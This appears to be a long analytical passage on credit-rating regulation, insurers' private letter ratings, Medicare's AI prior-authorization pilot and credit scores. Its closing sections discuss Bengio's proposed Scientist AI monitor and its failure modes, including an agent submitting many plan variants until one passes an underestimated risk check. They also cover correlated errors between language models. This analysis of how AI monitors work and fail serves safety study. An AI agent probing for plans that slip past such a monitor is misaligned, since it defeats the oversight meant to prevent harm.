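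### Section 939A and the principles of 2010

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank gave each federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. A neighbouring section removed ratings from several statutes, including the 1989 law that had barred savings institutions from holding junk bonds.

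In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's largest economies, published principles with the same aim. The board asked authorities to remove ratings from laws and standards wherever possible, and banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of relying mechanically on an agency's. The principles also covered fund mandates, collateral agreements and the assets that central banks accept or buy. But they were not binding, and the phrase "wherever possible" let each country decide how much to change.

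American regulators took more than a year to find replacements. The SEC did not remove ratings from its broker-dealer capital rule, where the term NRSRO had first appeared, until December 2013, or from its money market fund rule until 2015. Section 939A also did not bind state governments, which regulate insurers, or affect private mandates or contracts.

### What replaced ratings in American bank rules

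Regulators went back to relying on banks' own judgement about which bonds they may buy. The Comptroller of the Currency had taken this decision away from bank directors in 1936, when it directed them to the rating manuals. Under its 2012 rule, a security is investment grade if the issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments for the life of the security. The bank must expect full and timely repayment and a low risk of default. It may consult ratings, but a BBB- is no longer enough on its own.

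Under the new rule, a bank that wants to buy a risky bond can persuade itself that the issuer is sound, and an examiner then has to challenge that judgment case by case. The old rule, based on ratings, was easier to enforce, but under the new one a single agency's downgrade doesn't change what every bank in the country may buy on the same day.

Capital requirements needed something more precise, because a bank that judged its own securitisations could set its own requirement. In 2013 the bank regulators adopted a formula. It starts from the capital a bank would need if it held the underlying loans directly, and adjusts that figure as borrowers fall behind:

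adjusted requirement = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

K is the capital requirement on the loans, 8% for an ordinary loan with a 100% risk weight. W is the share of the loans in serious trouble, such as those at least 90 days overdue. A tranche entirely below the level of K adjusted for W requires a dollar of capital for every dollar held. Above that level, the requirement falls quickly as the cushion grows, to a minimum of 1.6%.

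The table applies the formula to $100 million of each of two tranches from a pool of such loans. The senior tranche has a 20% cushion. The other is the BBB tranche from the earlier CDO example, which bears losses between 4% and 8% of the pool.

| Rule | Loans in serious trouble | Capital for the senior tranche | Capital for the 4% to 8% tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule, with ratings of AAA and BBB | Any share | $1.6 million | $8 million |
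| 2013 formula | None | $1.6 million | $100 million |
| 2013 formula | 10% | $2.1 million | $100 million |
| 2013 formula | 30% | $13.6 million | $100 million |

The formula is much harsher on thin tranches, and harsher still on a CDO made only of them. Those thin tranches already need a dollar of capital for every dollar held, so every tranche of the CDO does too, including the one an agency would once have rated AAA. If this rule had applied in 2006, American banks would have had no capital reason to hold mortgage CDOs.

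The formula's results are less reassuring for new pools, as the first row shows. A new pool has no overdue loans, so its senior tranche would have needed exactly as much capital in 2006 as a AAA rating required. The formula relies on borrowers' payments so far, so it has the same weakness as the agencies' monitoring of old ratings.

### Why Basel and the European Union kept ratings

In December 2014 the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital standards for banks, proposed to base the capital requirement for a corporate loan on the company's revenue and debt instead of its credit rating. Many commenters objected that these measures captured risk less well than a rating did. A year later the committee proposed to bring ratings back.

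The Basel Committee's final standard, from 2017, lets each country decide whether banks may use ratings. Where they may, the bank must also do its own analysis. If that analysis shows more risk than the rating implies, the bank must raise the loan's risk weight by at least one step. It can never use the analysis to lower the risk weight. On paper this restores a human check against ratings that are too high, but the check depends heavily on supervisors because it requires banks to look for reasons to raise their own capital requirements.

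The European Union also aimed, in a 2013 regulation, to delete references to ratings for regulatory purposes from EU law by January 1, 2020, provided that suitable alternatives existed. Ratings were still in the EU's capital rules for banks after that date. A small bank can't easily build its own model of every borrower, and supervisors had just seen large banks' internal models underestimate risk and had little wish to rely on them more. American regulators found removal easier partly because their 2001 rule had used ratings only for securitisations.

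### Loss models for insurers' mortgage securities

State insurance regulators had tried a replacement for ratings before Dodd-Frank. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, calculate that downgrades would have quadrupled insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities between 2008 and 2009. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) instead stopped using ratings for these securities. From the end of 2009, it bought estimates of the expected loss on each residential mortgage security from PIMCO, a large bond manager. A year later, it began buying them for commercial mortgage securities from BlackRock, another investment firm.

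The arrangement ended rating shopping because the regulator chose the modeller, so insurers could not seek a more lenient one. PIMCO and BlackRock invested in such securities themselves, which might have tempted them to bias their estimates. Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this in the two firms' holdings and trades and found nothing unusual.

The NAIC changed the calculation as well as its source:

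capital requirement ≈ expected loss − amount the insurer has already written off

Suppose PIMCO expects a security to lose 43% of its principal, which makes it worth 57 cents on the dollar, and a life insurer records it at 60 cents. The 3-cent difference is 5% of the recorded value, which puts the security in a band with a capital charge of 4.6%, so the insurer needs $2.76 of capital for every $60 it holds. If the insurer instead writes the security down to 57 cents, the difference is zero. The charge drops to 0.4%, the same as for the safest bonds, and the insurer needs 23 cents of capital for every $57.

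The security is no safer in the second case. The insurer has only recognised the loss that the model expects. If the loss turns out to be 53%, the insurer will lose another $10 on each $100 of principal and will have 23 cents of capital to cover it. Becker and colleagues object that capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses, and the new rule left almost none for that.

Most insurers had already written their mortgage securities down by about as much as the models expected them to lose, so the capital savings were large. Becker and colleagues put them at more than $18 billion by 2010. Ellul's *Paper Spotlight* reports that a separate study by Hanley and Nikolova put them at $17.6 billion. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) reports that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system.

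Insurers responded by keeping mortgage securities that had fallen to junk. The junk share of their mortgage securities averaged 2.6% from 2005 to 2008, jumped to 22% in 2009 as the agencies downgraded them, and rose to 34% in 2015. In the rest of their bond portfolios, where ratings still set the charges, the share stayed at almost exactly 5% because insurers went on selling bonds that fell to junk.

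That contrast suggests that the capital rule was responsible, but mortgage securities differed from other bonds in many ways. Becker and colleagues therefore also compared mortgage securities on either side of the steps in the new capital charges. Two securities with nearly the same expected loss could fall on opposite sides of a step, so that one needed several times as much capital. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell the one with the higher charge, depending on the step. The journal version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), adds that financially constrained insurers held on to downgraded mortgage securities most.

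The reform had benefits. Hanley and Nikolova (2013), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities. They also became less likely to sell corporate bonds that had gained value just to improve their capital, which is how earlier downgrades had spread pressure to other markets. Since many downgraded securities eventually repaid most of their principal, insurers that kept them may have avoided large losses. But the capital relief also applied to new purchases, where it wasn't needed to prevent fire sales. Insurers with larger capital savings bought more low-rated mortgage securities. Becker and colleagues think these purchases added only modestly to the industry's risk because few new securities of this kind came to market.

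Replacing the agencies did not by itself cause the fall in capital. The NAIC could have bought PIMCO's estimates and still required a cushion above them, or kept ratings and lowered the charges. For the general problem, it matters more that PIMCO's expected-loss estimates went straight into insurers' capital requirements, just as Moody's grades had, and no one at the insurer or the regulator had to agree with them first. The NAIC had better control over who supplied the estimates than it had over who supplied the ratings, but it now had a single modeller for each type of security.

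### Ratings that no rule required

Private investors had no obligation to stop using ratings, and mostly they didn't. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner studied bond funds' investment policies in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* and found that the policies still commonly used ratings to limit what managers could buy years after the crisis. Trustees still wanted a limit they could easily check. This is evidence against the view that regulation created most of the agencies' power, though some funds may have used ratings to suit clients who were subject to rating-based rules.

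The Federal Reserve also turned to ratings in an emergency. When the pandemic froze the corporate bond market in March 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy companies' debt for the first time. To qualify, a company generally had to have been rated at least BBB- on March 22, the day before the announcement. In April the Fed added that a company downgraded after that date could still qualify if its rating was at least BB- when the Fed bought the debt. This change made Ford, which had lost its investment-grade ratings on March 25, eligible again.

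The fixed date shows that the Fed had learned from 2008. It wanted to help companies that the pandemic had harmed, and a rule that used current ratings would have excluded them as soon as the agencies downgraded them. Still, under the 2010 principles, central banks were supposed to make their own credit judgements about the assets they bought. Section 939A did not apply, because it covered regulations and the Fed set these limits in the terms of a lending programme. In a position similar to the Comptroller's in 1931, the Fed had days to decide which of thousands of companies were sound, and ratings were the only measure ready for use.

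### How a rating becomes an insurer's capital charge

Outside mortgage securities, insurance regulators had become more dependent on ratings. Analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can grade an insurer's bonds, but in 2004 the NAIC introduced the filing-exempt system to save them work. If an agency that the NAIC recognises has rated a bond, the insurer usually doesn't have to submit it for review, and the rating converts automatically into the NAIC grade that sets the capital charge. The NAIC recognises every NRSRO. More than 152,000 securities got their grades this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026).

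Until 2021 the NAIC used only six grades. All bonds from AAA to A- had the same charge, so an insurer could earn more interest at no cost in capital by buying the A- ones. The NAIC fixed this at the end of 2021 with a scale of 20 grades, close to the agencies' own. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, give the charges for two grades of junk bond:

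| Rating | Capital on $100 million before 2021 | Capital on $100 million afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

An insurer saves $2.87 million under the new scale if an agency rates a bond BB+ instead of BB-, whereas it saved nothing under the old one. The reform made the charges follow risk more closely as long as ratings were accurate, but it also made it worth paying for a rating that was a notch or two too high.

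### The growth of private letter ratings

An insurer can get such a notch without the rest of the market seeing it. A private letter rating goes only to the issuer and selected investors, but it counts for capital purposes just as a public rating does. Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 (1.5% of their bond portfolios) and $481 billion by 2025 (12.2%), according to *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. Swedroe summarises the study in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. Drexler and Polacek count $478 billion, about 8% of the assets in insurers' main accounts.

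For comparison, private mortgage securities made up 14.7% of all American insurers' bond and loan holdings at the end of 2008. Insurers' exposure to privately rated bonds is no longer small, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same group of insurers, and privately rated bonds are more varied than mortgage securities.

The agencies are different this time. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 95% of all outstanding NRSRO ratings, but three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, account for about 86% of life insurers' private letter ratings. Investors, not issuers, used to pay Egan-Jones. Drexler and Polacek say investors also pay for private letter ratings, but these investors want high grades because high grades lower their capital charges.

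By 2024, the NAIC's analysts had found that private ratings seemed much higher than the grades their own Securities Valuation Office would give the same securities, and had warned that this could leave insurers short of capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). But the office might have been too strict, and determining which grades were right required evidence on how the bonds performed.

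### What happened to privately rated bonds

Insurers' regulatory filings record whether each bond's grade came from a public rating, a private letter rating or the NAIC's own office. Li, Oh and Ricciardi used these filings to compare bonds with the same grade from different sources, across 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. They counted a bond as failing if the insurer took an impairment, a write-down required when it no longer considers a credit loss temporary. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated ones to be impaired within a year. The difference grew when the researchers compared bonds from the same company, to between 4 and 7 percentage points among junk bonds.

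Private ratings were also slower to change. Agencies downgraded about 3.5% of bonds in an average year, but privately rated bonds were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less likely to be downgraded. When privately rated bonds did become impaired, the impairments were deeper. This resembles the agencies' behaviour in 2006, when they left old mortgage ratings in place after the loans had begun to fail.

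The difference in accuracy disappears when one insurer reports a private rating for a bond and another reports a public one. Li, Oh and Ricciardi conclude that public scrutiny keeps agencies honest, because investors can see a bad public rating and hold it against the agency. That is plausible, but such bonds were never more than 3.4% of the privately rated ones in a given year, and issuers that have public ratings may also be easier to assess.

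Insurers' choices are harder to explain innocently. When a bond moved from the NAIC's own office to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell, but for bonds that moved to a public rating, rises and falls were about equally common. If the office were merely too strict, public ratings should have raised the grades as well.

Drexler and Polacek tested what drove insurers' demand for private ratings. They calculated how much the new 20-grade scale would raise or lower each insurer's charges on the bonds it had held in 2017, the year the NAIC disclosed the planned charges. From 2018 onwards, large insurers facing higher charges used private ratings more than other large insurers did. That difference would not be expected if insurers used private ratings to keep borrowers' information confidential, as they say. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life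 to Private (Rated) Credit*, found the same shift, especially among insurers with little spare capital. After they adjusted for inflated ratings, much of the reform's apparent effect disappeared.

The effect that Drexler and Polacek measured peaked in 2021 and was gone by 2025, while holdings kept growing. Avoiding higher charges can therefore explain the early growth of private ratings, but not all of the later growth. Insurers owned by private equity firms used private ratings more than other insurers did in both 2022 and 2025, the two years for which the paper reports details.

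### How much of the extra interest is default risk?

Drexler and Polacek also found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and otherwise similar terms. That is about the gap between public bonds rated A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart. This alone doesn't prove that the ratings were too high, because a bond that is hard to sell must pay more even if it is certain to repay, and ratings have never measured how easily a holder can sell.

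The researchers used data on defaults and sales to separate hidden default risk from poor liquidity. After adjusting for the rating and other features, privately rated bonds bought since 2020 were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than publicly rated ones, a difference of about one notch. A notch at that level was worth roughly 0.57 percentage points of interest. Insurers' sales suggested that poor liquidity accounted for about another 0.47 points. That leaves 0.22 of the 1.26 points unexplained, and all of these estimates are rough. Treating the whole difference as hidden default risk would have exaggerated the ratings inflation about threefold.

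The problem is larger than average among the bonds with better ratings. In the half of the sample rated about BBB+ or higher, default rates differed by 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to about three rating notches. The evidence is thin, since only 64 privately rated issues in the whole sample defaulted.

Once Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. Buyers seem to have judged the risk about right and charged for it, whereas investors in 2006 accepted low interest on AAA mortgage securities because they misjudged them. The capital rule, however, still relied on the private ratings. This is close to a pure case of Partnoy's regulatory licence, because a rating that is hidden from the market and predicts little still lowers the bondholder's capital requirement.

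The two main studies disagree about where the problem lies. Li, Oh and Ricciardi found it mostly in junk bonds, and Drexler and Polacek mostly in safer ones. The studies measured failure differently. Drexler and Polacek counted a bond as in default only when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest grade. The disagreement matters because junk makes up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. Neither study covers a severe recession. The Royal Gazette notes that the loss rates in the Columbia study were below 1% in fairly benign years.

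### The industry's reply

KBRA, one of the three agencies that dominate private ratings, published a rebuttal of the Columbia study in June 2026. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) argue that an impairment is an accounting event, not a test of a rating, because insurers can write down bonds that never default and may not write down a bond in the period when it defaults. They add that the data don't identify which agency rated each bond, so the study can't show that any particular agency was lenient. They also object that the study counts small and large impairments alike, although the version that Swedroe summarises does report on severity.

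Their best argument is that the extra capital needed would be small relative to what insurers already hold. The Columbia study estimates that private ratings are 2.5 to 3.3 notches too high, and that lowering all of them by two notches would have required an average of $4.5 billion more capital a year from 2021 to 2025. (Swedroe also reports a five-year total of $22.6 billion, but this counts much of the same capital repeatedly, because a capital requirement is a level to maintain.) KBRA's figure, from an earlier version of the study, is about $4 billion, which is roughly 0.5% of the life insurance industry's capital and would lower its capital from 868% to 830% of the regulatory benchmark. Even that estimate applies the two-notch cut to investment-grade bonds, for which the Columbia evidence is weaker.

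KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but the arithmetic is sound, and nothing in these studies suggests that the industry as a whole is close to insolvency. However, an industry average is a poor guide to which company might fail. AIG ran short of money in 2008 even though not every insurer did. The share of bonds with private ratings is about 10 percentage points higher at private-equity-owned insurers than across the industry.

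A defender of private ratings could also argue that the extra interest is fair payment for illiquidity. Life insurers are well suited to own assets that are hard to sell, because many of their policies last for decades. Drexler and Polacek found partial support for this argument, but they suspect that private ratings cause some of the illiquidity. A buyer who can't see a bond's rating, or doesn't believe it, will pay less for the bond. In their data, insurers sold 76% of public bonds with public ratings through brokers, but only 21% of public bonds with private ratings.

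### Checking the ratings that set the charges

The NAIC has tightened the rules on private ratings in stages. It first required insurers to show proof of the rating and have it updated every year. From 2022 they also had to submit the agency's report explaining the rating. Since January 2024, a bond without the report gets a grade equivalent to CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Drexler and Polacek think these requirements may explain why the effect of the capital reform faded.

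Disclosure only helps if someone has time to read the reports. According to Swedroe's summary, the volume of privately rated securities before the Securities Valuation Office has grown more than tenfold since 2018, with almost no increase in analysts. The office now misses the year-end deadline on more than 2,000 filings, up from about 800.

In August 2024 the NAIC voted to let the office challenge a rating it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. Drexler and Polacek describe this power as in force since January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that regulators had delayed it. The power would make a rating's effect depend again on human judgement, but only for the bonds staff have time to examine.

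A broader plan would examine the agencies as well as individual bonds. NAIC staff had warned against "blindly" relying on ratings, and in June 2025 the association hired the consulting firm PwC to help design a due diligence framework. PwC's first draft appeared in May 2026 and a revised one in October. Under the framework, the NAIC would compare each agency's ratings with past performance, concentrate on the types of bond where errors would hurt insurers most, and question the agency about its methods. Sanctions would start with closer monitoring. The NAIC would explain its tests but would not commit to publishing every formula. That seems wise, because banks had fitted their mortgage deals so precisely to the agencies' published models.

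Some commenters on the first draft objected that only the SEC may regulate NRSROs, under the 2006 law that also bars interference with their methods. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chairs the working group, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate and meant only to be a better-informed user of their work. The distinction is reasonable, since any customer can decide whose advice to accept. But it leaves the NAIC unable to correct a bad model, which only the agency itself could do.

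The framework was not yet in force in early November 2026. Comments on the revised draft had closed on October 26, and Mayer Brown reported that the working group still aimed to adopt it by the end of the year. After adoption, agencies that the NAIC already accepts would keep that status provisionally for 36 months if they still meet its existing criteria, have no seriously adverse findings in their latest regulatory examination and agree to supply data. Most of their ratings would still convert automatically into capital charges during that time.

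## 2019 to 2026: AI outputs that rules and contracts act on

The rule that converts a rating into an insurer's capital charge applies regardless of how the agency arrived at the rating. If an AI system proposes a rating based on a borrower's accounts and the agency's committee accepts it, any mistakes the system made carry through to the capital calculation as part of the agency's rating. Nobody outside the agency has to approve a rating before it takes effect, although the issuer or investor who pays for it can dispute it with the agency, and insurance regulators have voted to let their own analysts challenge some ratings.

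It is hard to tell how much of this work agencies give to AI. In December 2024 Canada's securities regulators asked firms whether the use of AI in financial markets called for new rules. Morningstar (2025), which owns the rating agency DBRS, replied the following March that DBRS did not use generative AI in its rating process. It argued that Canada's existing rules for rating agencies were sufficient because they apply whatever technology an agency uses.

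Morningstar judged a model's risk mainly by how predictable it is. It wanted regulators to concentrate on generative systems, whose output varies and is hard to explain, and to leave simpler models alone. But S&P's mortgage model before 2008 would have been rated low-risk by this standard, since its faults lay in its data and assumptions. One of the Canadian rules that Morningstar cites comes closer to addressing those faults. It requires an agency to reconsider its models when the assets behind a structured security change significantly, and to issue no rating if the information is too poor to support one.

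The EU's AI Act lists systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but the list does not mention ratings of companies or securities. Cash and Tkachenko (2025), in *The Regulatory Perspective*, consider what the Act means for rating agencies and identify co-regulation, in which public authorities and firms share the work of regulation, as the chosen approach to AI. Regulators would then rely partly on the agencies to explain what their own systems do.

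### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, offers a clearer case of payments that follow an AI-assisted judgement. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies use AI to review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

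A doctor in these states can ask the company for approval before treating a patient. If the company refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare's claims contractor denies the claim without further medical review, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. A doctor who doesn't ask first must send the company the patient's records after treatment, and the contractor then pays or denies the claim as the company decides.

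The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this arrangement in a legal decision in May, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). It found that the contractors still formally approve or deny claims but are "bound by the determinations" of the technology companies. CMS's parent department had told GAO that the pilot was voluntary and did not change Medicare's coverage criteria. GAO answered that the technology companies may have volunteered, but doctors' participation was "largely involuntary". It concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect.

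The software does not refuse treatment by itself, because CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal. CMS also notes, however, that these clinicians work for the companies. Critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* object that a busy clinician will often defer to the AI. CMS does not require a clinician to confirm the approval of a request made before treatment, but a clinician must review every claim from a doctor who did not ask first. Mistaken approvals cost Medicare money, but a patient can go without treatment if a request is wrongly refused.

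### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their refusals avert. For a request made before treatment, the formula is:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that contractors in the state already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps CMS from paying for savings it would have made anyway. If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, the averted spending is $1,800. A quarter of that is $450, which CMS then adjusts for the company's quality score.

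| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $450.00 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $427.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $405.00 |

The worst possible score therefore costs the company a tenth of its fee. An approval earns it nothing.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against needless refusals. A doctor can resubmit a request any number of times. The company pays for each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. It loses that payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

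How well the financial safeguards work depends on how many doctors persist. Suppose a company refuses a request it should have approved, and that reviewing a resubmission costs it $50. If doctors resubmit and win 60% of the time, the company can expect to gain:

(40% × $450) − (60% × $50) = $150

On these assumptions, wrongful refusals would lose the company money only if doctors overturned more than 90% of them. The calculation leaves out audits, which could make refusals unprofitable if CMS catches enough of the wrongful ones and punishes them heavily. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, quotes CMS's own actuary as warning that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

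Contesting a refusal is also harder than it looks from the list of safeguards. Resubmissions and requests to talk with another clinician both go to the company that refused the first request. A formal appeal to Medicare is possible only after the contractor has denied a claim, so the doctor has to provide the treatment first, knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay unless the appeal succeeds. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no denied claim to appeal, and the company can keep its fee.

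CMS also lets reliable doctors skip the reviews. If a doctor makes at least 10 requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them, the doctor is exempt for a year or more. This should spare careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but it gives the company another reason to refuse requests. If the company refuses two of a doctor's 10 requests, the doctor stays in the system, where the company can earn more fees from later refusals.

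### WISeR's first results

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the WISeR pilot began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their findings for January to June. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments in the pilot by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

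The study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, as Neprash acknowledged. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring advance approval. Any such requirement adds paperwork and delay, so some doctors and patients will give up even if every reviewer is human.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records of the pilot. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) describes letters from those records in which CMS warned four of the six companies about delays and other problems during the first three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised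 questions, and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, whose Ohio website was not working a month after it should have opened. Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start, and Zyter said its problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

Cohen (2026), writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that an earlier batch of the records shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the warning letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. He cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

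The letters show that CMS can supervise these companies more directly than the SEC could supervise rating agencies, because CMS hired the companies, wrote the criteria they apply and can stop paying them. But most of the warnings concerned missing letters and broken websites, which are much easier to detect than a plausible refusal of treatment that a patient needed.

Congress could still end the WISeR pilot. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on December 11, 2026.

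### A choice of credit scores

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. In the mortgage market, it helps determine whether the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will buy a loan from a lender and on what terms. For decades, according to their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), any loan sold to them needed a score from a single model, Classic FICO, whenever the borrower had one.

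A 2018 law told FHFA to create a process for approving other credit score models, and the agency issued rules for testing them in 2019. It now lets lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. National Mortgage News' *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge* notes that VantageScore is a product of the three credit bureaus that supply the underlying records. Both scores come from statistical models, not chatbots, though VantageScore's developers used machine learning to score people with little recent credit history. In April 2026, FHFA announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* that Fannie and Freddie would accept the new scores from approved lenders, and it later extended the choice to all lenders.

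The lender buys the score and usually passes the cost on to the borrower. A borrower can dispute a mistake in a bureau's records but can't challenge the formula that turns those records into a score.

*Concerns Linger About Lender Choice on Credit Scores* (Hollier, 2025) reports that some economists expect lenders to choose whichever score is higher. Fannie and Freddie would then earn less, because they charge less to guarantee loans to borrowers with better scores. This is rating shopping with two agencies, so the same arithmetic applies. If both models use the same scale and have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, a lender that always submits the higher score will overstate borrowers' scores by about 11 points on average.

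The actual figure is probably lower because both models use the same three bureaus' files, so a mistake in a file affects both scores. If the correlation between the errors is 0.8, the average inflation falls to about 5 points. Many borrowers would see no difference, but some could qualify for cheaper loans. Fannie and Freddie could make up the lost revenue by charging slightly more on every loan, but then lenders that don't shop for scores would subsidise those that do.

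There is no good evidence yet on whether lenders are doing this. VantageScore claims that its model supplied the only score for more than 9% of the loans that Fannie and Freddie turned into securities between May and August 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul*. Lenders might have chosen the model for its higher scores, its price, or its ability to score more people. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher would need both scores for each loan, including the one the lender didn't submit.

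### A probability that blocks an action

Some AI researchers want to give a model's estimate this kind of automatic force on purpose, as a safety measure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, meaning one that would explain and predict but would not pursue goals or act in the world. It would form theories about what it has observed and answer questions by weighing them. One proposed use is to check the actions of an AI agent, a system that does act on its own.

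Suppose an agent managing a company's computers proposes to delete a set of old files. Before the deletion goes ahead, Scientist AI considers several theories about what the files are. For each theory it estimates how probable the theory is, given the evidence, and how likely the deletion would be to cause serious harm if the theory were true. It multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results:

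probability of harm = sum of (probability of each theory × chance of harm if it is true)

| Theory about the files | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are spare copies | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| A few are still in use | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| They are a hospital's only patient records | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The total is about 0.52%. If the company has set a threshold of 0.1%, the software blocks the deletion, even though the files are probably harmless copies. This is an advantage of the design, because a system that acted only on the likeliest theory would have allowed the deletion.

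But suppose Scientist AI gives the hospital theory a probability of 0.01% when it should have given it 1%. The total drops to about 0.02%, and the agent deletes the files. The software can't catch this error, because it only compares the estimate with the 0.1% threshold and has no other information about the files. The agent would also delete the files if Scientist AI never generated the hospital theory, or if its definition of harm left out lost records.

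An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), explores a more cautious test. The system finds the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, then compares the chance of harm under that theory alone with the threshold. In the table this is the hospital theory, which gives a 50% chance of harm. The test protects much better against a theory that is unlikely but still plausible. But in the second case the hospital theory's product drops to 0.005%, below the products for the other two theories. If the spare-copies theory takes up the missing probability, it has the largest product, so the estimate falls to 0.01% and the deletion goes ahead.

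A threshold for single actions also doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.09% chance of causing harm, every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 59%. An agent that can submit many versions of a plan might find one whose risk the estimator underestimates, as bankers did with the rating agencies' published models.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The design is still a proposal, so nobody pays for its estimates yet, and whoever deployed it would have to decide who could overrule them. A person could review the actions it blocks, but the dangerous errors would be among the actions it allows, and reviewing those would take far more work.

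### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An obvious precaution is to ask a second model, ideally from another company. Like a second credit rating, a second model helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first, so that a disagreement between them can alert someone to an error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models' answers on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

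If two models are both wrong on the same 8% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, a person who checks only their disagreements will miss errors on 4.8% of all questions. If their wrong answers matched at the random rate, she would miss errors on 2.7%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying from a second supplier may therefore help least among the best models, which an insurer or a government would most want to use.

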